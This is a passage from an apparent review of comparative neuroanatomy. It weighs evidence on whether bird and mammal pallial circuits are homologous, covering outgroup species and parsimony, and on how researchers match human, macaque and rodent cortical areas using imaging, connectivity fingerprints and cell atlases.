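This convergence also weakens every comparison between adult birds and adult mammals. If neurons from different embryonic sources can become almost indistinguishable within one chicken, then a chicken neuron and a mouse neuron can resemble each other without having evolved from the same ancestral cell type. Comparing enhancers does not avoid the problem, because the converged neurons also had the same regions of DNA open.

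Zaremba therefore looks for more than a high score before calling two cell types homologous. The match should appear in mammals, birds and other reptiles, and it is more convincing if the cells also have similar embryonic origins. The claustrum-like neurons of the mesopallium do well on this test, but the similarity between the nidopallium and the upper cortical layers does badly because it is not found in lizards or turtles.

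A missing match is also hard to interpret. One mesopallial type had no good counterpart in mice or lizards. It could be new in birds, or the other lineages could have lost it. It could also be an old type whose gene activity has changed too much to be matched.

### Transcription factors or working genes

To avoid mistaking convergence for shared ancestry, researchers can compare only some of the genes. Transcription factors help fix a cell's type, so they may preserve a record of its ancestry. Effector genes, such as those for ion channels and receptors, carry out the cell's functions, so natural selection may change them whenever those functions change. If the two kinds of gene lead to different matches, many researchers rely on the transcription factors.

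Colquitt and colleagues found that the song neurons of finches resemble different mouse brain regions depending on which genes are compared. They divided the genes that finches share with mice into transcription factors and all others. The neurons of HVC and RA most resembled the neocortex in the activity of the other genes, but in transcription factors they most resembled the olfactory areas and the amygdala, which come from the ventral pallium. As a check, the team ran the same comparison on mouse forebrain neurons, and both sets of genes matched those neurons to the same regions. The song neurons were also closer to the turtle's DVR than to the part of its cortex that corresponds to the neocortex. The team concluded that the song neurons have a ventral identity and separately evolved activity like that of the neocortex in genes other than transcription factors.

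This is good evidence for Puelles's side, but it assumes that transcription factors are harder to borrow than working genes. Marquez, Lagousis, Colquitt and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this assumption in *Gene regulatory co-option drives birdsong neural circuit specialization*. They sequenced the song regions of Bengalese finches and the tissue around them. Each type of song neuron had a close relative just outside its region, and these relatives resembled excitatory neurons in chickens, which do not learn song. The song neurons had no good match in chickens.

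The output neurons of RA use two transcription factors that birds usually switch on in other kinds of cell: *MAFB* in certain inhibitory neurons and *EMX2* in astrocytes. In RA's neurons, each factor appeared to control many of the same genes that it controls in its usual cells. The researchers then put the finch version of each factor into the forebrains of chick embryos. One factor alone was enough to make the chick's excitatory neurons switch on part of the song neurons' gene programme.

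The experiment shows that a lineage can reuse a transcription factor, along with the genes it controls, for a new purpose. It also shows why song regions are a risky sample of the DVR. Their neurons are specialised even compared with those of other birds, and they may differ from mammalian neurons for reasons unrelated to the rest of the nidopallium.

In chicken embryos, nidopallial neurons express the transcription factor *DACH2* from an early age. Hyperpallial neurons lack it at first, but the most mature of them begin to express it late in development, so the convergence includes a transcription factor. Another transcription factor, *NR2F2*, still distinguishes the nidopallium from the hyperpallium in one of the neuron types that the two regions share in adults. Only some transcription factors, then, continue to indicate where a neuron originated.

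Hecker's results show that focusing on transcription factors does not settle the question by itself. The enhancer comparison depends entirely on the sites where these proteins bind, yet it matched the nidopallium with the upper neocortex, a match that Colquitt and colleagues had attributed to genes that don't code for transcription factors.

The stage of development at which researchers compare species may matter more than which genes they choose. Gene activity differs less between species in embryos than in adults, and young neurons do not yet perform many of their adult functions. When Zaremba compared chick embryos with mouse embryos, the nidopallial lineage was closest to the developing amygdala, piriform cortex and entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. In adults, most of the nidopallium had shown no clear match to any of these regions. But the mouse embryo data contained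 too few cells from outside the neocortex and hippocampus to tell which of the three is the counterpart.

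## Evidence from comparing many species

Comparing chickens with mice can show that their brains are alike, but not why. If both species have a feature, they may have inherited it from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. If only mice have it, either the line to mice gained it or the line to chickens lost it. Better data from the same two species doesn't help, because the comparison doesn't show what the ancestor was like.

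When two species differ in a trait, biologists can infer which one changed by looking at an outgroup, a species whose line split off before the two split from each other. For birds and mammals, the closest living outgroup is the amphibians, whose line split off about 350 million years ago, some 30 million years before the bird and mammal lines separated. If salamanders and mice have a kind of neuron that chickens lack, chickens most likely lost it.

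### Counting changes on a tree

Biologists write the relationships among four of these groups as (amphibians, (mammals, (lizards, birds))), where each pair of brackets encloses the descendants of one common ancestor. They then look for the evolutionary history that needs the fewest changes along the branches, a rule called parsimony.

The three-station circuit is a simple example. According to Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, mammals, birds and other reptiles all have such a circuit in the pallium, and nobody has described one in amphibians. If the amniote ancestor had the circuit, a single change explains this pattern. Either the circuit arose after the amphibian line split off, or it is older and amphibians lost it. Only a more distant outgroup, such as fish, could distinguish these two possibilities. If the amniote ancestor lacked the circuit, it must have evolved at least twice, once in mammals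 and once in the ancestor of lizards and birds. Parsimony therefore supports a common origin.

This also weakens one argument for convergence, that no such circuit is known in amphibians. Even if amphibians definitely lack it, the circuit could have evolved once in the 30 million years before mammals and sauropsids diverged.

The result changes when the count includes how the circuits develop. For example, Karten compared the neocortex with the DVR. The neocortical circuit grows from the dorsal region and its output neurons form first, whereas the DVR circuit grows from the ventral region and, at least for sight and touch, its input neurons form first. A common origin therefore requires three changes, because evolution had to produce the circuit, move it to another region in one lineage and change the order in which its neurons form. Separate origins require only two, because each circuit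 could have arisen in the place and order it has now.

This count depends on how much weight each change gets. Suppose that gaining a whole circuit counts as *g* changes, and that a new region or a new birth order counts as one. A common origin then requires *g* + 2 changes and separate origins require 2*g*, so a common origin requires fewer changes whenever *g* is more than 2. Nobody knows the right value of *g*, so researchers will conclude that such circuits are convergent if they think they evolve easily, and homologous if they think they evolve rarely.

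Lizards and birds also have a circuit in the dorsal region, which the comparison between neocortex and DVR leaves out.

| Group | Circuit from the dorsal region | Circuit from the ventral region |
|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | None described | None described |
| Mammals (mouse) | Neocortex; output neurons form first | None of this kind; the region makes olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala |
| Lizards (gecko) | Dorsal cortex; output neurons form first | DVR; input neurons form first |
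| Birds (chick) | Hyperpallium; no fixed order | DVR; input neurons form first for sight and touch |

When both circuits are counted, the history with the fewest changes has three. The amniote ancestor gained a circuit in the dorsal region, the sauropsids later added another in the ventral region, and birds lost the fixed birth order in the dorsal one. If mammals and sauropsids had gained their dorsal circuits separately, the total would be four. On this count, the neocortical circuit is homologous to those of the gecko's dorsal cortex and the bird's hyperpallium, but the DVR circuit evolved separately. The two histories differ by one change, and that difference rests partly on birth dates from eight gecko embryos.

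### What lampreys have

The count records the circuit as a single feature that an animal either has or lacks, but atlases of cell types in more distant relatives suggest that its parts may have evolved at different times.

Lampreys are the most distant of these relatives. Their line split from that of jawed vertebrates about 515 to 645 million years ago. In *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023) sequenced 159,381 cells from the brains of adult and larval sea lampreys and compared the adult cells with a mouse atlas. Many broad families of cells matched, including the excitatory neurons of the forebrain. The lamprey also has inhibitory neurons that match those from two zones of the mammalian subpallium. Some of these neurons lie in the pallium, so they probably migrate there as they do in mammals.

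The lamprey's pallium has three layers: an outer one of fibres, a middle one of excitatory neurons, and an inner one that mixes excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons express genes that, in jawed vertebrates, mark cells that receive input, connect within the forebrain or send output. But the genes occur in different combinations in the lamprey, so Lamanna and colleagues could not pair a lamprey neuron with, say, a layer 4 neuron. They also found no division into dorsal, ventral, lateral and medial regions. An area that anatomists had called the medial pallium turned out to belong to the part of the brain behind the pallium, next to the thalamus. They conclude that the rest of the lamprey pallium corresponds to the whole pallium of land vertebrates, which is a field homology at the scale of the entire pallium.

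Other researchers see a closer match. *Lampreys and spinal cord regeneration*, a history of lamprey research, reports a current view that lampreys have a "blueprint" of the vertebrate brain, with connections and neuron types like those of the neocortex. Lamanna and colleagues also think that the core cell types of these circuits arose in the ancestors of all vertebrates. But if the genes have since been reshuffled, studying lampreys can show that the ancestral pallium received input and sent output, though not which of a bird's neurons descend from which ancestral ones.

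### What salamanders have

Salamanders are a closer outgroup, and their pallium does have regions. In *Cell type profiling in salamanders identifies innovations in vertebrate forebrain evolution*, Woych, Ortega Gurrola and colleagues (2022) sequenced forebrain cells from the Iberian ribbed newt, *Pleurodeles waltl*. They sorted the neurons into 47 excitatory and 67 inhibitory clusters, then pooled the newt cells with cells from a lizard, a turtle and a mouse and clustered them again to see which species' cells grouped together.

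The main classes of inhibitory neurons matched between newts and reptiles, so they date from before the first amniotes. Results for the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a region of the reptilian forebrain, were mixed. The middle of the DVR connects heavily with the hypothalamus. Its neurons grouped with those of the newt's ventral pallium and shared several transcription factors with them, so these cells probably go back to the common ancestor of amphibians and reptiles.

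The front of the reptilian DVR, which receives sight, sound and touch signals from the thalamus, matched the newt brain less closely. Some of its neurons grouped with those of a small area beside the newt's olfactory bulb. However, the shared genes were mainly for the cells' working parts, such as a glutamate receptor and a potassium channel, and transcription factors typical of the newt area were inactive in the reptiles. Woych and colleagues therefore suggest that the reptiles' sensory neurons in this region are evolutionarily new.

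Their tracing experiments suggest that these neurons could have evolved from neurons that handled smell. In four newts they injected the front of the ventral pallium with a tracer that travels back along axons to the cell bodies. It labelled cells in the olfactory bulb and a few in the thalamus. In early sauropsids, the smell neurons could have lost their smell input and specialised in signals from the thalamus. Zaremba's chicken data fit this, because the main input neurons of the nidopallium resembled smell neurons in the mouse.

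The newt's dorsal pallium is the important comparison for the neocortex. Its neurons grouped with those of the mouse's hippocampus, subiculum and entorhinal cortex, and they did not express *Satb2* or *Rorb*, two genes that help specify neurons in the neocortex and the reptilian dorsal cortex. Reptiles, unlike newts, had one type of neuron that grouped with the input neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex. The neurons that run from layer 5 to the brainstem and spinal cord, and those that run from layer 6 to the thalamus, formed clusters containing only mouse cells.

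The parts of the neocortical circuit seem to have evolved at different times. Woych and colleagues propose that the layer 4 input neurons arose first, in the amniote ancestor or earlier, and that the two types of output neuron arose later, in mammals. Geckos have output neurons in the dorsal cortex, but on this evidence they are not the same types as in a mouse. If that is right, the idea that the circuit evolved only once fits the input neurons better than the circuit as a whole.

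The weakness of this evidence is that newts may be poor stand-ins for the ancestor. *The Evolutionary Origin of the Mammalian Isocortex* reports that neuroanatomists regard amphibian brains as secondarily simplified, meaning that they evolved from more complex brains. Woych and colleagues accept that salamanders could have lost the input neurons. Another atlas, *Single-cell analyses of axolotl forebrain organization, neurogenesis, and regeneration* (2022), found neurons similar to those of the amniote hippocampus, dorsal cortex and lateral cortex. But the axolotl is also a salamander and would share any loss that happened in an early salamander, so frogs would be a better check.

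Tracing studies give some support to the idea that amphibians never had an input area like the neocortex's. Roth (2007) reports that fibres from the front of the amphibian thalamus run mainly to the medial pallium, the counterpart of the hippocampus, and only partly to the dorsal and lateral pallium. If amphibians had once had a neocortex-like circuit and simplified it, one might expect more of these fibres to reach the dorsal pallium.

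### Fish and repeated origins of the dorsal pallium

Studying fish could help researchers decide whether amphibians lost something, but fish forebrains are hard to compare with those of land animals. In most vertebrates, the walls of the embryonic forebrain bulge outwards around the ventricle. In teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, the pallium folds outwards instead, which rearranges its parts. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon* notes that researchers have proposed several models of this folding, which match the same parts of the fish brain with different parts of other brains, and that the question remains unresolved.

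Striedter and Northcutt (2021), in *The Independent Evolution of Dorsal Pallia in Multiple Vertebrate Lineages*, doubt that the fish and amniote versions of the dorsal pallium are homologous at all. For about fifty years, most specialists thought that the earliest vertebrates already had one. Striedter and Northcutt's evidence comes from the olfactory bulbs, which send fibres to most of the pallium in lampreys, hagfish and lungfish, but none to the region called the dorsal pallium in teleosts, in sharks and their relatives, or in amniotes. Lungfish are more closely related to amniotes than teleosts are, so the animals without these fibres do not form a single branch of the evolutionary tree.

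On the older view, an existing dorsal pallium lost its smell input three times. Striedter and Northcutt suspect instead that a dorsal pallium arose three times, each time as smell fibres withdrew from part of the pallium and other senses took over the space. Both views require about three events, so parsimony doesn't favour either. Their case depends more on the weak support for the older view, because anatomists often identify a dorsal pallium by little more than its position. The lamprey atlas shows no separate dorsal region, which fits their proposal.

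The proposal doesn't affect the match between the neocortex and the hyperpallium, because it treats the amniote dorsal pallium as a single case. It does make fish less useful as an outgroup. Even a confirmed three-station circuit in a teleost's dorsal pallium would not show that the ancestor of birds and mammals had one.

### Turtles, geckos and alligators

Comparing more sauropsid species shows which features of the bird brain are old. Jiménez and colleagues mapped gene activity in the pallium of a turtle and a gecko. Both animals have a dorsal cortex divided into two parts by the genes *Satb1* and *Satb2*, as well as medial and lateral cortices and a dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) with similar organisation. They conclude that the last common ancestor of all amniotes had these territories.

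The evidence traces the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) only as far back as the common ancestor of living reptiles and birds. Lizards were the first to branch off among living sauropsids, so anything that geckos share with turtles probably goes back to that ancestor. Tracing a structure further back requires a match in mammals or amphibians. The medial cortex matches the hippocampus in mammals and the medial pallium in newts. The DVR has no match in either group as a large sensory structure, although some of its neurons match those of newts.

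Turtles have a thickened strip of pallium along much of the length of the forebrain, whereas in geckos the strip is confined to the front. Geckos also have a cluster called the nucleus sphericus, which turtles lack. From these two species alone, researchers could not tell whether the long strip is an old feature that shrank in geckos or a new one that evolved in turtles.

Alligators are crocodilians, the closest living relatives of birds. Briscoe mapped the alligator's upper forebrain in a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, and a 2018 paper from the same laboratory compared alligators with birds. Both animals have many neurons with the gene activity of association neurons in the neocortex, which connect parts of the cortex with one another. In alligators these neurons form a mass in the DVR that looks like the mesopallium of birds. The mesopallium is therefore probably older than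 birds, which fits the match that Zaremba found in lizards.

### Must a homologous circuit develop in the same way?

The parsimony count gives a mixed history, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that neither bird circuit is homologous to the mammalian one. They reach a different conclusion because they count a circuit as homologous only if it has kept its developmental programme. They call cells with similar gene activity but different developmental origins convergent. They define homology this way partly because development influences wiring. In the mammalian cortex, neurons descended from the same progenitor connect with each other more often than with other neurons.

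*The proto-cortical amygdala* uses a similar rule to argue that amphibians have no true equivalent of the mammalian basal nuclei. Part of the amphibian pallium does a similar job, but it develops differently.

Critics of this rule argue that development can change while the adult structure stays the same, which the biologists John True and Eric Haag named "developmental system drift" in 2001. A well-studied example is the vulva of roundworms, the opening through which they lay eggs. In both *Caenorhabditis elegans* and its distant relative *Pristionchus pacificus*, the vulva develops from the same three cells in a row along the belly. In *C. elegans*, a nearby cell of the gonad triggers this by releasing a growth factor similar to one that mammals use. Ralf Sommer's laboratory in Germany found in 2008 that a different set of signals, the Wnt pathway, triggers it in *P. pacificus*. Worms missing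 one gene of that pathway had no vulva. Biologists still regard the two vulvas as homologous because the worms' common ancestor had one.

Defenders of the developmental rule can reply that the worms' vulva still comes from the same cells, and only the signal has changed. By contrast, the DVR and the neocortex, both parts of the pallium, differ in their source, the order in which their neurons form, their progenitors and the gene activity of their excitatory neurons. The vertebrate gut is a better case for the critics, since it forms from different parts of the embryo in sharks and lampreys. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues can point to the cerebellum, which has kept its order of neuron formation across the amniotes. The cerebellum shows that a brain circuit can keep its developmental programme for 320 million years, but it doesn't show that every circuit has to.

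The gecko results also create a problem for the rule. The gecko's dorsal circuit forms in much the same way as the neocortical one, so by the developmental test the two could be homologous. If they are, the amniote ancestor had a dorsal circuit, and so did the ancestors of birds. Either the hyperpallium descends from that circuit, with its birth order changed, or birds lost the old circuit and evolved another in the same place. The first history is simpler, and it is a case of developmental drift. It is therefore safer to treat shared development as strong evidence for homology than as part of its definition. A difference in development is still evidence against homology, and that evidence is stronger for the DVR, where both the region and the birth order differ.

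### Homologous cells in separate circuits

The circuit could also be partly inherited and partly convergent. In a 2015 review on levels of homology, Jennifer Dugas-Ford and Clifton Ragsdale argued that birds and mammals can share homologous types of neuron even though the structures containing them are very different. On this view, the amniote ancestor could have had input and output neurons that were not yet linked in a three-station chain. Each lineage could then have wired these cells into a similar circuit, which would make the cell types homologous but the circuits convergent.

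The review built on the same laboratory's marker-gene test of Karten's hypothesis. In *Cell-type homologies and the origins of the neocortex*, Dugas-Ford, Rowell and Ragsdale (2012) chose genes that mark the same cortical layers in both rodents and carnivores, which reduced the risk of relying on a peculiarity of mice. They concluded that the input neurons of layer 4 and the output neurons of layer 5 are conserved across amniotes, though their arrangement differs greatly. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, a 2026 study, likewise describes cell types as evolving largely independently of how the tissue is laid out.

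In the salamander study, Woych and colleagues also found that the input type of layer 4 is shared with reptiles, but they found the output types of layer 5 only in the mouse. They compared thousands of genes, while Dugas-Ford and colleagues tested a small set of marker genes. The disagreement is not only about birds, because Dugas-Ford and colleagues placed the layer 5 type in the reptilian cortex, where Woych and colleagues found no match for it. Cells may also share marker genes because they have the same function, as the convergence within the chicken's pallium shows.

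Colquitt's finch experiment, which linked neurons' gene activity to their connections, would be worth repeating in turtles and frogs. It would show whether input and output neurons in these animals use the same transcription factors as those in mice, and whether a third group of neurons connects the input neurons to the output neurons.

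## Evidence from brain imaging and atlases: matching mouse and monkey areas to human ones

Specialists agree that all mammals inherited the neocortex from a common ancestor, but they often disagree about which part of a monkey's or a mouse's neocortex corresponds to which part of a human's. Neuroanatomists divide the neocortex into areas, patches that differ from their neighbours in cell layers, connections or function. Hayashi, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *The NonHuman Primate Neuroimaging & Neuroanatomy Project*, list published counts of 178 to 200 areas for humans and 91 to 161 for macaques, whose line split from the human one about 25 million years ago. Unless researchers have simply drawn finer borders in humans, some human areas have no macaque counterpart of their own.

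Tracer experiments could settle many of these matches, but researchers can't do them on people. MRI works on both species, and researchers use the scans in three main ways. They align the surfaces of the two brains, compare how areas are connected, or compare brain activity while both species watch the same film.

### Aligning cortical surfaces

A macaque's brain has a volume of about 90 cubic centimetres and a human's about 1,400, and the two fold differently. To compare positions, researchers remove the folds and stretch one surface over the other:

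1. Software traces the surface of the cortex in a scan of each species and inflates it into a smooth sphere.
2. The researcher marks landmark areas that anatomists can identify independently in both species. Common choices are the primary visual cortex, which has a distinctive striped layer, and MT, an area that responds to visual motion and contains a lot of myelin, the fatty sheath around axons.
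3. The software deforms the monkey's sphere until its landmarks lie on top of the human ones, and stretches the cortex between them as smoothly as it can.
4. The researcher reads off where each monkey area ends up on the human surface, and how much the cortex around it had to stretch.

This method uses Geoffroy's criterion of position to calculate matches. It is reliable near the landmarks but becomes a guess further away, because the software assumes that the cortex between landmarks expanded smoothly. If the human lineage gained an area there, the software would stretch a neighbouring monkey area over it. Hayashi and colleagues report that humans and macaques differ most in the prefrontal, parietal and lateral temporal cortex. These regions support thought, emotion and social behaviour, and have few well-established landmarks.

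Landmarks can also be in unexpected places. MT lies in the lower wall of a deep groove in the macaque's temporal lobe, but further down the side of the brain in humans. Researchers disagree even about some areas early in the visual pathway. *Using a Cross-Species Common Space Approach* (Duyck, Braunlich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of V4, an area that handles colour and shape. Its upper part forms a separate area in macaques, but apparently not in humans.

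### Connectivity fingerprints

The neuroscientist Richard Passingham and colleagues proposed that each cortical area has its own set of connections, which can identify it as a fingerprint identifies a person. To make a fingerprint, a researcher picks a set of target areas and measures how strongly the area under study connects with each. The researcher then makes fingerprints for many areas in the other species and looks for the closest match.

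Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a human area and two monkey areas have these connection strengths with four targets:

| Area | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Summed difference from the human area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human area | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – |
| Monkey area A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Monkey area B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The four differences for area A are 0.1 each, which add up to 0.4. For area B they are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 2.1. Area A has the smaller sum, called the Manhattan distance, so it is the better match. Some researchers also use cosine similarity, which compares the shape of the two fingerprints and ignores their overall level. Identical shapes score 1. Area A scores 0.98 and area B scores 0.42.

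Researchers measure the strengths with functional MRI or diffusion MRI. Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, and areas whose activity rises and falls together are probably connected, directly or indirectly. Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water, which moves more easily along bundles of axons than across them, so software can estimate the routes of the bundles. Raw values differ greatly between species, so researchers usually rescale them. *Connectivity Reveals the Relationships between Human Brain Areas*, a comparison of human language areas with macaque areas, rescaled each value to between 0 and 1 before calculating the distances.

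"Target 1" has to be the same area in both species, or the numbers in that column can't be compared, so the target areas must already be matched. *Connectivity Fingerprints*, a review of the method, describes a comparison of human and macaque prefrontal cortex that used targets anatomists had already matched by their cell layers. When a match is doubtful, researchers may drop the target. *Interspecies Differences in the Connectivity of Ventral Striatal Components* used 14 targets but left out areas in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, because earlier work had found large differences there between humans and macaques. The method can therefore add to a set of accepted matches but can't establish the first ones. Karten's match between the entopallium and layer 4 had the same weakness, since it depended on a match in the thalamus.

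Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using whole bundles of fibres as the targets. A connectivity blueprint lists how strongly each point on the cortex connects with each major bundle, and anatomists can recognise many of these bundles in both species. *Whole brain comparative anatomy using connectivity blueprints* tested the method on MT by searching the whole macaque cortex for the points whose connections were most similar to those of the human area. These points were in the lower wall of the groove, where anatomists had already placed the macaque's MT.

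Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent and divergent connectivity patterns of the arcuate fasciculus*, used blueprints to compare the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle important for human language, in macaques and humans. It arches from the temporal lobe, where the brain processes sound, to the frontal lobe. The team placed areas from both species in one abstract space, where areas with similar connections lie close together, and measured the distance between each macaque area and its accepted human counterpart. The average distance was 0.037 for temporal areas and about twice that, 0.074, for frontal ones. The human bundle also reaches the middle and lower temporal lobe, which the macaque's mostly doesn't.

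The same study tested the accuracy of diffusion MRI. The researchers injected viruses into the frontal cortex of four macaques to make neurons there fluoresce, then followed single axons under a microscope. They compared the axons' routes with the routes that software had reconstructed from scans of the same species. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the average was 0.42. It was above 0.55 in the middle and rear of the bundle but only 0.14 near the front. Diffusion MRI is therefore least reliable where the bundle enters the frontal lobe, which is also where the species seemed to differ most, so some of the measured difference may come from the method.

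Scans also miss the details that mattered in the bird dispute. Hayashi and colleagues point out that imaging cannot detect in which layer a connection starts or ends, so a fingerprint can't show whether two areas share a three-station circuit. In functional MRI, most researchers have compared anaesthetised monkeys with awake people, and anaesthesia changes the state of the brain, according to *Probing Brain Function in Awake Monkey* (2026), a report from the Japanese brain-mapping programme Brain/MINDS.

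### Watching the same film

Dante Mantini and colleagues looked for brain areas that respond alike in humans and monkeys, regardless of location. According to Popular Science's *To Compare Human and Monkey Brains*, they scanned 24 people and four rhesus macaques as they watched 30 minutes of a Clint Eastwood western. The people watched once and the monkeys six times, while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

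Each point in the brain then has a time course, a record of how its activity rose and fell during the film. The researchers correlated the time course of an area in one species with the time courses of points throughout the other species' cortex, a method that requires no landmarks or target areas. An area that responds to faces becomes more active each time a face appears, so activity in its counterpart should rise and fall at the same moments. The team first tried the method on areas that anatomists already considered matched, and then on areas whose counterparts were unknown.

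The method measures function, so by itself it finds analogues. Mantini and colleagues nevertheless concluded from it that some human regions had expanded during evolution and others had taken on new functions. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote a commentary on the work, considered the method clever but was not convinced by these conclusions. A change in an area's function can produce the same result as a change in its location, because in both cases the expected place no longer responds as predicted.

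Newer versions compare patterns of activity across many points in the brain. Duyck and colleagues showed the same videos to three monkeys and nine people and used software to map all the brains into one common space. The software looks for the transformation that makes the brains' activity patterns at each moment of a video as similar as possible. *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys* (Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to films, still images and tasks, and aligned the signals in time as well as space. It found the same broad order of visual areas in both species, but areas late in the macaque's visual pathway shared more information with earlier areas of the human pathway, especially during films.

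Researchers have identified possible macaque precursors of the human regions for reading and for thinking about other people's minds. Macaques can't read, and humans have had writing for only a few thousand years, so the common ancestor had no region for reading. The human reading region and its possible macaque precursor could still be homologous as brain areas if both descend from the same visual area in that ancestor, even though only the human one is used for reading.

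### Human areas without a monkey partner

A search by fingerprint always returns a closest area, even if no true counterpart exists, so researchers have to decide how close a match must be to count. A common check is to shuffle the fingerprints at random many times and count how often an equally good match appears.

In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (2026), Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues applied this check to the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the human brain that helps people judge how well they will do at a task. Few human areas have connections so unlike those of any macaque area. The researchers trained four macaques to choose between two problems, both of which involved reporting which way a cloud of dots was moving. In one, the direction was obvious but the reward was uncertain, and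 the number of dots showed the odds of receiving it. In the other, a correct answer always earned juice, but the direction could be hard to see. To choose well, a monkey had to estimate its own chance of answering correctly.

All four monkeys could do this, though less well than people and mainly when the problem was fairly easy. In scans, activity in area 45a followed the animal's chance of success, and activity in the neighbouring area 47/12o followed the odds of a reward. The team then used focused ultrasound to disrupt each area in three monkeys. Disrupting 45a impaired the monkeys' judgement of their own performance, and disrupting 47/12o impaired their judgement of the odds. In people, the single anterior lateral area handles both judgements.

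Neither monkey area's fingerprint matched the human area's significantly better than the other's did. But when the researchers merged the two, the merged fingerprint was closer to the human one than about 98% of 1,000 shuffled versions were. They then searched the entire human brain for the point that best matched the merged fingerprint and found it inside the anterior lateral area.

This result depends on the choice of targets. The merged fingerprint matched on eight targets that were active during the task. The species clearly differed on a wider set of 22 areas unrelated to the task, where the human area had stronger links with several parietal areas. Among the eight, the frontal pole, the very front of the brain, was an exception, because the human area connects strongly with it and the two monkey areas do not.

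Miyamoto and colleagues propose that an area duplicated in the human line and the copy took on connections from its neighbour. This would explain why humans still have versions of 45a and 47/12o, each with a fingerprint like the monkey's. If they are right, the new area and its parent together are homologous to one monkey area, much as Lankester matched ventricles in pairs. To check whether the area is new in humans or was lost in macaques, researchers would need an outgroup such as marmosets, whose line split off before the macaque and human lines separated.

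The evidence for other candidates is weaker. *Shared and Unique Neural Codes for Biological Motion Perception* looked in monkeys for a counterpart of the human posterior superior temporal sulcus, which responds to the way people and animals move. In three monkeys, one region had a similar pattern of activity. But that region did not respond more to upright moving figures than to upside-down ones, so the researchers did not count it as a functional match. This is evidence that no monkey area does the same job in the same way. A monkey area could still have evolved from the same ancestral area as the human one and work differently now.

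### From mice to humans

The primate and rodent lines split about 70 million years ago, and a mouse's cortex is small and smooth, but its cells still match human ones well. In 2019 Rebecca Hodge, Trygve Bakken and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle sequenced RNA from nuclei in the human temporal cortex and compared the results with data from mouse cortex cells. The broad classes matched one to one. Both species have layer 5 neurons that send axons out of the cortex, and the same main classes of inhibitory neurons. Finer types were harder to pair. Even matched cells differed in number, position and the activity of many genes, including some for serotonin receptors, on which many psychiatric drugs act.

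Matching cell types between mice and humans does not show which brain areas correspond. The broad cell classes occur across the neocortex, so finding layer 5 output neurons in a patch of mouse cortex does not identify the patch. To translate results between the species, researchers need atlases, but mouse and human atlases divide the brain differently.

Glinsky (2026), in *Cross-species digital xenocortication model delineates molecular correlates of human brain connectome*, a preprint from November, paired gene activity in human brain regions with wiring in the corresponding mouse regions. Of 21 sets of human data divided at the scale of lobes, 13 matched an entry in the mouse atlas. All 13 were from regions below the cortex, and the eight unmatched sets were all cortical, including the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. Glinsky attributes this to the atlas, which divides the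 mouse cortex into areas and has no entry as large as a human lobe. This match rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of the human brain has a mouse counterpart.

Glinsky then split the human cortex into areas that the mouse atlas also names. This gave 73 paired regions, but only 13 were in the neocortex. In mice, regions with similar gene activity tended to be more strongly connected, with a correlation of 0.42. When Glinsky replaced the mouse gene data with human data from the paired regions, the correlation with the mouse wiring fell to 0.23. Imperfect pairs, real differences between the species, or the different techniques used to produce the two sets of gene data could explain some of that fall.

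Some groups are trying to avoid the mismatch between atlases. *Whole-brain phenotype mapping between humans and mice* introduces TransBrain, software that translates whole-brain patterns between the two species, in either direction, through a shared mathematical space. At a 2025 conference, Yazhe Zhai, Ye Wu and colleagues presented a way to divide the human and macaque cortex jointly, by shape and connections, so that both maps have the same parts from the start. Their abstract is in the *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (Dell'Acqua, Descoteaux and colleagues, eds., 2025).

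### Do rodents have a prefrontal cortex?

Doctors link the prefrontal cortex with schizophrenia, depression and other disorders. Most experiments on how it works use rats or mice. Whether these animals have a prefrontal cortex depends on the criterion used to define it.

In 1948 Jerzy Rose and Clinton Woolsey proposed defining the prefrontal cortex as the cortex that receives its main input from the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus. Rodents have a prefrontal cortex by this definition. In 1995 the neuroscientist Todd Preuss objected that this definition was too loose. Much of the primate prefrontal cortex is granular, meaning that it has a clear layer 4 full of small cells, but rodent frontal cortex has no such layer. Preuss concluded that rats are probably not useful models of the human dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a granular region on the upper side of the frontal lobe that supports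 working memory (holding information in mind for a short time). They might still be good models of other frontal areas, such as the cingulate cortex on the inner wall of each hemisphere.

Laubach, Amarante and colleagues (2018), in *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?*, review what happened when researchers tested the match:

- **Connections.** The mediodorsal nucleus also sends fibres to a rodent area that moves the eyes, neck and jaws when researchers stimulate it, which makes it look more like a motor area than a prefrontal one.
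- **Damage.** Rats with damage to the prelimbic area, on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, did worse at a task in which they had to alternate between two places after a delay, but they recovered. Damage to this part of the cortex did not impair them in another test of spatial memory, the radial arm maze.
- **Recordings.** In macaques, dorsolateral neurons keep firing while the animal remembers a location. Several laboratories searched for such neurons in rats and found few. When rat neurons did fire throughout a delay, the animal was usually doing something, such as holding down a lever or keeping its body still.

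Laubach and colleagues propose that the areas on the inner wall of the rodent's frontal lobe correspond to the primate's cingulate cortex. Their argument relies partly on the human brain's curve from front to back, which is nearly absent in rats. The front of the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, bends 1.84 times as sharply in humans as in rats. When the researchers rotated the positions of three rat areas to allow for this curve, the areas fell near three divisions of the human cingulate region.

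| Rodent area | Proposed primate counterpart | Brodmann's number |
|---|---|---|
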